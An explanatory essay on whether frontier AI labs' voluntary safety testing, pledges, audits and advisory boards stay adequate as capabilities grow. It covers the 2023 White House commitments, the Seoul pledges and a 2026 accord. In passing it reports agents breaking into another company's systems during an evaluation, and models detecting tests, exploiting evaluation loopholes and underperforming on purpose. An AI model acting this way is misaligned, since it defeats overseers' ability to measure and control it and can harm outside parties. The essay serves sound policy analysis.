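# Whether voluntary, expert-advised safety work at AI laboratories will stay adequate as capabilities grow

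## The argument that voluntary safety work is enough for now but not for later

Frontier developers, usually called laboratories, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, write their own rules for responding to the results, and invite outside experts to advise them. No law requires most of this work, and the companies can change or end it themselves. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of the practice into law but that most of it remained voluntary. The AI accord that the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is also voluntary,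 according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

One common view is that voluntary safety work is adequate for today's AI systems but won't be for later ones. This view includes a fairly specific prediction about how danger and oversight change as models improve, and that prediction could turn out wrong at several points.

### What a laboratory does before it releases a model

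The work usually starts with threat modelling, which means working out who could misuse a model to cause serious harm, by what route, and what they would need besides the model. Staff then run capability evaluations to test whether the model can do dangerous things, such as helping a novice with a pathogen or breaking into a network. They also do red-teaming, in which people or other models act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave.

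The company compares the results with its safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do if they are found. The framework contains capability thresholds, levels of ability that should trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Once the safeguards are in place, staff estimate the remaining risk, and executives then decide whether to proceed. Some staff write up the estimate as a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

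The decision to use a new model inside the company also matters, because this internal deployment often comes before public release and can be risky in itself. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says that the company introduced monitoring of everything its Astra model does during a task, including its written-out reasoning. OpenAI also introduced a "mandatory" evaluation before wider internal use to look for misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of goals that its developer or user did not intend. OpenAI set this requirement itself and can change it.

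Voluntary safety work does catch problems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices build biological weapons, so they added safeguards before release.

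### What outsiders can make a company do

Outsiders take part in this process in four roles, which are easiest to rank by what happens when the company dislikes what they say.

An adviser gives an opinion, which the company is free to ignore. An evaluator tests a model or a company's safety practices and reports the results. These carry more weight than advice because a bad result is awkward to explain away, but the company normally decides what the evaluator may see. Brundage and colleagues note that access to non-public information usually rests on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access to training, testing and internal use, sees far more, but that access doesn't confer the power to stop a project.

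An auditor checks a company's claims against a stated standard, using non-public evidence. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a claim is true (such as a figure for the computing power used in training), from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. They define a frontier AI audit as one that does both. An audit is more useful the less the auditor has to take on trust, so they propose four levels of assurance. They describe the lowest as the peak of current practice in AI and say that the top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor could rule out being deceived by the company about something that matters only at the highest level. An auditor who finds a serious breach also needs somebody else to act on it.

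A regulator has legal authority to demand information and, where the statute provides for it, to set standards, block a release or punish a breach. An analysis in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes an arrangement between voluntary work and regulation, the self-regulatory organisation. One example is FINRA, through which the American finance industry governs itself with binding rules that the government must approve and can modify. The closest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, to which every major laboratory except xAI belongs. It coordinates risk management among its members, but it has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

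### What "adequate" means

A good deal of the disagreement comes from people using "adequate" for different things. Splitting it into four questions helps:

1. Does the process see the danger?
2. Does it see the danger in time?
3. Can anyone stop the work?
4. Does the process hold when holding is costly?

A safety process is adequate only if the answer to all of these questions is yes. An excellent test is no use if it finishes a month after release, and a committee's veto is no use if the committee gives way whenever a rival is about to launch. Advisers and evaluators can help a company notice more problems and notice them earlier, but they cannot stop a release against the company's will.

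### The premises

The argument then runs like this:

1. Today's voluntary process catches most serious faults, and society can absorb and repair the harm from the ones it misses.
2. As models become more capable, a single missed fault can do more harm.
3. The voluntary process does not improve fast enough to make up for this. Reviewers get less time, tests become less informative, and stopping becomes more expensive.
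4. So at some level of capability, a process that used to be adequate stops being adequate.
5. Laws and inspectorates take years to build, so work on them has to begin before that level arrives.

The argument depends mostly on the empirical claim that the voluntary process won't keep up. A serious rival claim is that the models that create the danger can also help to find it. Lehane says that OpenAI wants automated researchers, working under human supervision, to use each generation of AI to make the next one safer and easier to control. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as calling AI systems potentially the "best tools for defending" against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. If safety work speeds up as quickly as everything else, the voluntary process might stay adequate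 for a long time. But the companies have yet to do this research, and they would have to use the new ability for safety when they could use it for the next product.

The argument's premises, if true, show that voluntary work will fall short, but not that law will do better. A statute can give somebody the power to stop the work, but it cannot make a test more informative, and it can go out of date. Bengio and colleagues give an example of rules going out of date. Some rules use the amount of computing power used in training to determine which models need extra care, but developers have since found that they can make a model more capable by using more computing power while it answers.

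One version of the argument followed a May 2024 summit in Seoul, where sixteen technology companies agreed to a set of safety commitments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* responded that such policies were useful as one layer of defence but insufficient alone, because companies can break them without serious repercussions and the pursuit of profit erodes them. This objection is about enforcement and would apply to weak models as much as to strong ones.

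Peter Wildeford puts more emphasis on time in his version of the argument, *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which he wrote from the Paris summit of February 2025. He first defends voluntary work. Airlines, he says, adopted safety practices through their own associations, and these practices later became the foundation of formal regulation. AI could follow the same route, from company policies to joint commitments to accepted best practice to law. But he worries that aviation had decades to do this and AI may have a few years.

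### A missed fault does more harm

As capability grows, a safety process that works now could fail in four ways. The simplest is that each mistake does more harm. Wildeford's example is the Austin Dam, which collapsed in 1911, killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. Industries often learn safety this way, which works as long as failures stay local enough for someone to learn from them. A fault in an AI system that could attack infrastructure or help make a new pathogen might not leave a chance to learn. Faults can also spread. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one flaw can cause failures in many places at once.

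Some invented numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose that a laboratory's models develop 20 serious faults a year, that the process misses 5% of them, and that each missed fault does 10 million dollars of harm. The expected loss per year is

20 × 0.05 × $10 million = $10 million.

Society can live with that. Now suppose that later models develop faults at the same rate but each missed fault does 10 billion dollars of harm. If the process still misses 5%, the expected loss is 10 billion dollars a year. To hold it at 10 million, the share of missed faults *m* has to satisfy

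20 × *m* × $10 billion = $10 million,

which gives *m* = 0.00005, or one fault in 20,000. The harm per fault went up a thousandfold, so the process has to become a thousand times less likely to miss one.

A laboratory that has 20 faults a year to catch and misses one in 20,000 would miss one every thousand years on average, but it could not prove from its record that it was this good. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, if something has not happened in *n* independent tries, its true rate is below 3/*n* with about 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than one in 20,000, the laboratory would have to catch 60,000 faults in a row, which would take 3,000 years. So a clean record with today's models is very weak evidence that the same process is good enough for models whose faults are this harmful.

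The example is heavily simplified. The number of faults won't stay at 20, and real faults don't arrive independently. A blind spot in the tests lets through every fault of the same kind, so a real process might have a long quiet stretch and then several failures together. A single average also hides the case that worries people most, the rare fault that nobody can undo. On the other hand, the example treats harm as automatic once the process misses a fault, although quick detection and a good emergency response can reduce it. The example leaves out the models' benefits, so it can't show how much loss people should accept in exchange. It also assumes that a company fixes every fault it finds, and the thousandfold jump is purely an assumption. The one-in-20,000 figure is the same for anyone who runs the process, including a government.

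### Less time and weaker tests

Audits and laws can also fall behind changes in AI systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the models and the software around them. Legislation is much slower than auditing. Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also describes political institutions as slow.

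The problem is most serious with agents, AI systems that act in the world with limited human oversight, because they can do damage before anyone decides whether to release them. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. A main checkpoint just before public release comes too late to prevent this kind of harm.

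Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the tester learns little about how it behaves in real use. Brundage and colleagues expect this problem to grow because more capable systems are more likely to perform badly on purpose. They add that systems built from several interacting models will be harder to understand from their outputs.

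Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, so he has a stake in the conclusion that a company's own tests are not enough. But the *International AI Safety Report*, which makes no policy recommendations, agrees about the tests. This is worse for the arithmetic above than a rise in the share of missed faults would be, because nobody knows the share any more. A laboratory could be missing half of the dangerous abilities and still see clean test results.

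### Stopping costs more

A company that finds a danger still has to act on it, and the more valuable the models become, the more it gives up by waiting. Bengio and colleagues note that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Wildeford describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone would be better off if all the companies were careful, but each company gains by being less careful, whatever the others do.

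Even a company with no rivals would have too little reason to stop, because many of the possible harms fall on third parties. Suppose (these numbers are also invented) that a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and that stopping would cost the company $500 million. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society should want the company to stop. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, its own expected loss is $100 million, and going ahead looks sensible to the company. More capable models make this worse, because the possible harm can keep growing but a company can't lose more than it is worth.

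Wildeford's example of this happening in practice is Google, which announced in 2018, after employee protests, that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the commitment in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. There is also evidence the other way. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reproduces a post in which Amodei says that Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Such a delay is a real disadvantage for a company in a race, but Anthropic chose whether to delay and for how long.

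A reader who replied to the Center for AI Safety gave the best argument for voluntary commitments that critics tend to skip, which is that breaking one harms the company. The company looks untrustworthy to its staff and to regulators, and it may face claims for deceptive advertising or for misleading its shareholders. Large organisations also find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures once they exist. All of this seems right, and it explains why voluntary commitments hold as often as they do. But as models become more valuable, companies give up more by keeping their promises, and there is no obvious reason for the penalties for breaking them to grow too. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that this is a coordination failure that more goodwill would not fix, which would put a perfectly sincere company in the same position as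 a cynical one.

### How fast capabilities are growing

The argument depends on capabilities growing quickly, and by most accounts they are. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Task length therefore at least tripled in a year, doubling every seven to eight months at the slowest. The figure covers only some coding tasks, and Bengio and colleagues stress that the same systems still fail at tasks that look easier. The evidence also stops in December 2025, which makes it old by the standards of the field.

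In September 2026 Lehane wrote that agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. This figure and the earlier one of half an hour can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the tasks differ, the required reliability probably differs, and the later claim comes from a company describing its own product. In June 2026 Amodei gave a third measure, writing that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He also has a product to sell, and the share of code that models write reflects how much companies use them more than how hard the work is.

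None of these figures measures danger. They are much better evidence that reviewers are short of time than of any particular increase in the harm a missed fault would do. They also don't guarantee any particular rate of progress over the next few years. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

### Who holds which view

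President Trump is the most powerful supporter of the view that voluntary work is enough and that law would slow progress. The Associated Press reports that he has encouraged "self-policing" and sees the industry as vital to global competition and a driver of the stock market. A critical article in Just Security says that his administration's national policy framework aims to dissuade Congress from overseeing frontier development and to override state rules on it.

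Wildeford doesn't share this view, but he gives better reasons for it than most of its supporters do. One is that existing law covers a lot. When a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting, regulators fined him $6 million under a 1991 law on robocalls. Another is that rules written in advance are often bad. The US law on environmental review was meant to protect the environment, but it has delayed clean energy projects, with full reviews sometimes taking more than four years. A third is that voluntary practice can acquire legal force by itself, because courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do.

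These are good reasons as long as a court can deal with the harm afterwards. The fine came after the calls had gone out. If a fault causes $10 billion of harm, or harm that nobody can reverse, a later penalty is a much poorer substitute for stopping the work in time.

Wildeford and the heads of some of the laboratories want voluntary work now and binding rules later. The best reason for this order is that laws based on practices companies have already tried are better than laws based on guesses. In 2026, several of them decided that the time for binding rules had come. Amodei asked in June for compulsory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and said that stricter rules might have to follow, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Common Dreams reports that by the end of November he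 was also proposing a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use powerful new models to develop their successors. Lehane says that the prospect of AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and that OpenAI now supports some California bills it had not endorsed before because of the recent jump in capabilities.

The companies have an interest in shaping the rules they will live under. The larger difficulty is that binding law can't be passed as soon as somebody decides it is needed. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 seats for the Democrats in the next House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67. If capabilities reach the dangerous level before there are enough votes, safety will depend on voluntary work that even its defenders say is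 inadequate at that level.

The third group thinks that voluntary work was never enough. The Center for AI Safety reports that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former members of OpenAI's board, argued in 2024 that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that the government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), welcomes the laboratories' recent promises of transparency but says that these reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

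This group objects to who decides, whatever the level of capability. They still have to explain the cases in which the process worked, such as the extra safeguards of 2025. The obvious reply is that adding a safeguard costs a company far less than shelving a model, and only the more expensive cases can show how far a company's willingness to hold back a model goes. Amodei comes close to this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

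## Pledges to governments from 2023 to 2026

AI companies have promised governments three times since 2023 that they would test their models for dangerous abilities and let outsiders help. They made these promises at the White House in 2023, at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and at the White House again on 29 September 2026. None of the promises was legally binding. The 2023 promises are old enough that researchers have checked them against what the companies did.

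### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and the chipmaker Nvidia, followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The short document contains eight promises. The companies promised to test every major public release through "internal and external red-teaming", with help from independent experts. The testers were to look at bias, weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy itself or control physical systems. Companies also promised to publish safety evaluations, to reward outsiders who report faults, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

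The red-teaming promise applied only to public releases, so a company could use a new model internally for months without being required to have it tested by outsiders. It also applied only to models more powerful than the company's existing best, which left out smaller models however risky they were. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the July version was narrower still, covering only models beyond the whole industry's frontier. A company in second place could have signed it and kept releasing models without the promise ever applying. The White House changed this threshold in September.

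Wang and colleagues found that the government set up no way to monitor the companies' promises or to tell the public how the companies were doing, and a company that broke a promise faced no penalty.

The companies that signed the 2023 commitments intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". No such federal regulations are in force. President Biden put some binding requirements into an executive order, but President Trump revoked them in January 2025 (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). A bipartisan federal bill, the Great American AI Act, was still a draft in June 2026 (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). California has filled part of the gap with a law that makes incident reporting compulsory for frontier models. The 2023 text doesn't specify whether a state law counts, or who decides when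 a regulation is similar enough to replace a commitment. The commitments therefore remain in force on paper, more than three years after the first companies signed them.

### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues, who work at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, used the wording of the eight promises to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise on model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. The researchers then searched what the 16 companies had published about themselves up to 31 December 2024. A company got a point if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

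The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%.

Companies scored lowest on their promise to guard their model weights. Wang and colleagues give two different averages for it, 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, and only the lower one fits the rest of their data. Each of the 16 companies could earn one point on each of three indicators, for a total of 48. Eleven companies scored nothing and none of the other five earned all three points, so the total can't be more than 10 points, or 20.8%, while an average of 22.9% would need 11.

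The next lowest average, 34.4%, was for rewarding outsiders who report faults, where eight companies scored zero. Companies did even worse on some individual indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk area the White House had listed. They were also the only two to get credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) test their models directly. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

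These scores measure disclosure, so they can make a company look worse or better than its conduct. A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. Only one of the eight promises was to report publicly, and a company with excellent security has a good reason not to describe it in detail. The 17% is therefore poor evidence about how easy the weights are to steal.

Scores can also be too generous. The companies choose what to publish about themselves, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other behaviour conflicted with it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies also got some points without having to do anything. The highest average, 92.2%, was for labelling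 AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies don't make models that produce either. The average among the eight that do was 83.9%.

The 53% is best read as showing that, 17 months after the first signatures, outsiders who searched hard could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. It doesn't show that the companies broke the other half of their promises, but it is still a poor result for a scheme meant to earn public trust.

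### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The sixteen companies that signed in Seoul were a more international group, including xAI, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. They repeated the promise of internal and external red-teaming. Each company also made a more ambitious promise to publish a safety framework, say what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The frameworks they went on to write are the most visible product of any of the pledges.

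The pledges on outside involvement were weakly worded. Companies promised to consider external evaluations where appropriate. They also promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders helped assess the risks, which a company could do by stating that none had.

The Seoul commitments also gave no one the power to check whether companies kept them. Rost describes them as voluntary pledges by self-selected participants. A company that breaks them risks little beyond its reputation. Governments at Seoul set up an international network of AI safety institutes to coordinate testing, but Rost reports that it has weakened since the United States withdrew from joint testing. The UK's institute can't compel a company to hand over a model, and if a company refuses, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

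### The Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence carries the signatures of President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first to sign in 2023, are not on the list. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. Each company promises four layers of control:

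- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed

This is an important improvement on the 2023 text because the controls apply during training as well as deployment, so they can cover a model long before its release. Companies also promise that their models won't hack or get into technical systems in unintended ways, which evidently relates to incidents like the one at Hugging Face in July.

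But the promise about outside checks has a major weakness, because the auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company plans to review one in every thousand of its agents' sessions and does so, an auditor could truthfully report that its controls are operating as intended, even if one in a thousand is far too few.

The companies are also largely free to choose their auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories didn't agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that they didn't define who is qualified to make an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help to design a company's controls and then assess them. It could also agree to a narrow scope, leave out the major risks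 and give a favourable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but that doesn't make her wrong about the gap.

President Trump called the Accord morally binding, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), but violating it would not have been illegal for a company.

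### What has happened since September

The closest thing to an overseer is a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. iDNES.cz reports that President Trump assigned it to coordinate federal work to keep America leading the world in "super intelligence". That is a rather different job from supervising companies. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

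On 3 December the task force and the signatories met and agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have a committee of its board meet by then to review whether it is complying with the Accord.

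The dates are an improvement because anyone will be able to check in early 2027 whether Meta has hired an auditor. Wang and colleagues could not get a clear yes or no on most of the 2023 promises. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying the meeting "adds heft" to an accord it still calls nonbinding.

But none of the announced deadlines is for finishing or publishing an audit. The order is also odd, because companies are to hire auditors up to a month before they have minimum standards for the controls those auditors will examine. The companies stressed that standards for such audits still need developing, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report on the same statement. They agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that xAI had stayed out of. If the task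 force's 120 days began on 15 October, they end in mid-February, about two weeks after the last deadline.

OpenAI has linked some of its contracts with outside evaluators to the Accord. But a timetable was the main achievement the signatories announced as a group in the nine weeks after signing.

### How voluntary commitments compare with other regimes

Rost, writing before the Accord, compared six ways of governing AI, one of them borrowed from nuclear inspection. He rated each on six conditions that political theorists set for legitimate authority:

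- Legitimacy: the people subject to decisions get public reasons that they could reasonably accept.
- Accountability: somebody independent can see what the governed party does, demand a justification and impose consequences.
- Corrigibility: somebody outside can correct or halt the AI system.
- Non-domination: the people affected can contest decisions.
- Subsidiarity: decisions are in the hands of the lowest level that can make them well.
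- Resilience: the arrangement survives the failure of one part.

| Regime | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US courts' sentencing software | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
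| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| International nuclear inspection | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| Laboratories' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

Only five of the 36 ratings are "failing", and four of those are for voluntary commitments. Rost gives them these ratings because the laboratories write the commitments, choose the tests and interpret the results, and nobody outside can demand an explanation, impose a consequence or take over if a laboratory's own safety work collapses. He rates the commitments a little higher on corrigibility because laboratories have delayed or restricted some models.

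These ratings depend heavily on the judgement of Rost, who developed the framework, chose the cases and did all the scoring. He says that another analyst could reasonably disagree on borderline ratings, and that someone could argue for "failing" on corrigibility too. The accountability rating looks slightly harsh. He writes that none of its three conditions functions, but Wang and colleagues could confirm about half of the 2023 promises from public documents, so the public does get some information. If the Accord's auditors do serious work, they will produce more, although much of it may go only to the company's own board.

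A deeper problem is that several of the bad ratings follow almost automatically from the commitments being voluntary. If no outside body can overrule a company, its commitments will rate badly on accountability and non-domination however safe its models are, so a laboratory with a perfect safety record would get much the same ratings as a reckless one. The table is therefore good evidence of who holds power, but weak evidence of how much danger the commitments fail to prevent.

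It also can't show that voluntary work becomes less adequate as models improve, which is the claim that matters most here. Rost admits that he can't tell from his sample whether voluntary commitments rate badly because the models they cover are so capable or because companies designed weak commitments.

### What the pledges changed

Pledges are attractive because they can be made quickly. The companies signed the Accord about eleven weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and Congress could hardly have passed a major law in that time. Pledges are quick partly because they leave difficult questions open. Companies can agree to an independent audit sooner, for example, if they don't have to define one. The 2023 signatories promised to work on "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", and Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count. The vague wording was a main reason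 their two scorers disagreed on nearly a quarter of the marks.

Supporters also say that pledges spread good habits, such as outside red-teaming, from the careful companies to the rest. There is little evidence for this. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing business better. If they are right, the commitments mostly recorded what the leading companies were already doing. Nobody measured the companies before they signed, so the study can't confirm this. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge on what they changed because of it. The deadlines announced in December include no such report.

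The Seoul pledges did better on this point, because a company has either published a framework or it hasn't. The Accord might do better still. It commits xAI and Nvidia to hiring an outside auditor, and neither was among the six best performers on the 2023 promises, which xAI never signed.

A pledge can become the text of a later law. The White House described the 2023 commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", and OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, lists them among the existing building blocks of a federal safety framework. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg calling the Accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on.

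This could still happen, but the companies' wording has weakened. In 2023 they wrote as if their promises would fill the time until regulation came. In the Accord they write only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The politics have also changed. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A government that takes this view can use a pledge as a reason not to pass a law.

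## Advisory councils and oversight boards at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The Accord of September 2026 commits each company to an independent committee of its board, and AI companies have some experience with similar bodies. The outside councils that Google set up in 2019 and OpenAI set up in 2025 could only advise. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, however, can halt a release, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors.

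Outsiders who do more than advise can hold a vote or a veto. A vote gives them a share in making a decision, or in choosing the people who make it, but little power if they are in the minority. A veto lets its holder block a decision alone, but not choose what happens instead.

| | Google's council | OpenAI's Well-Being council | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
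| Who appoints it | Google | OpenAI | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic |
| What it sees | Nothing (it never met) | Briefings from the company | Safety evaluations of major releases | Not public |
| What it may decide | Nothing | Nothing | Whether to halt a release | Who holds most board seats |
| Whether it publishes its advice | Google planned a summary | No | Its 2024 review, but not its decisions on models | No |
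| How it can end | Google dissolved it | OpenAI can dissolve it | The parent's board can change it, after notifying California | Under a trust agreement that is not public |

### Advice without a vote

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members included several academics and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James over her views on transgender rights and immigration, and one of the academics resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

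The council never gave any advice, so it is unclear whether Google would have listened. But the case shows how weak a position advisers start from, because the members' standing came only from Google's choice of them, and they lost that standing when the staff rejected the choice. The pressure on the council had little to do with whether any AI system was dangerous.

OpenAI's council lasted long enough to disagree with the company. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes its members as researchers and experts on how technology affects emotions, motivation and mental health, whose role is to advise and ask questions. The council had eight members, none of them a suicide-prevention expert, according to *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, a news report from the time. It had met once by then, to get to know the teams working on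 ChatGPT and on Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

The disagreement was about "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. A Wall Street Journal investigation, carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, describes a meeting in January 2026 at which OpenAI told the council it was going ahead despite the members' earlier reservations. The members unanimously opposed the plan, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to use the feature.

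The second warning was a good one. The system OpenAI was building to guess users' ages at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that error rate the system would have let in about 12 million of them. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* also said the council's concerns seemed well-founded.

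In March 2026 OpenAI delayed the launch, which it had planned for the first quarter, saying that other products had priority. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that internal concerns and technical problems also played a part. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* gives much the same account of the council's opposition. As of March the company still intended to release the feature eventually, so it hadn't accepted the council's advice, which was at most one of several reasons for the delay.

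The public learned about the dispute only because people talked to a newspaper. Without the leak, OpenAI could have launched adult mode while pointing to its council of experts, and people would reasonably have assumed that the experts approved. When a council's advice is secret, the council can make a product look safer than its members think it is.

### November 2023: a board dismisses Sam Altman

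A body with formal power can also fail to enforce its decisions. In November 2023 a nonprofit board legally controlled all of OpenAI, including the commercial company in which Microsoft and others had invested. On 17 November four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days OpenAI agreed to reinstate Altman under a mostly new board, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, agreed to leave.

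OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it. But most of the company's value lay in its staff, who could leave, and Microsoft had the money and computing power to hire them. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since they were about to sell some of their shares at a company valuation of around $86 billion.

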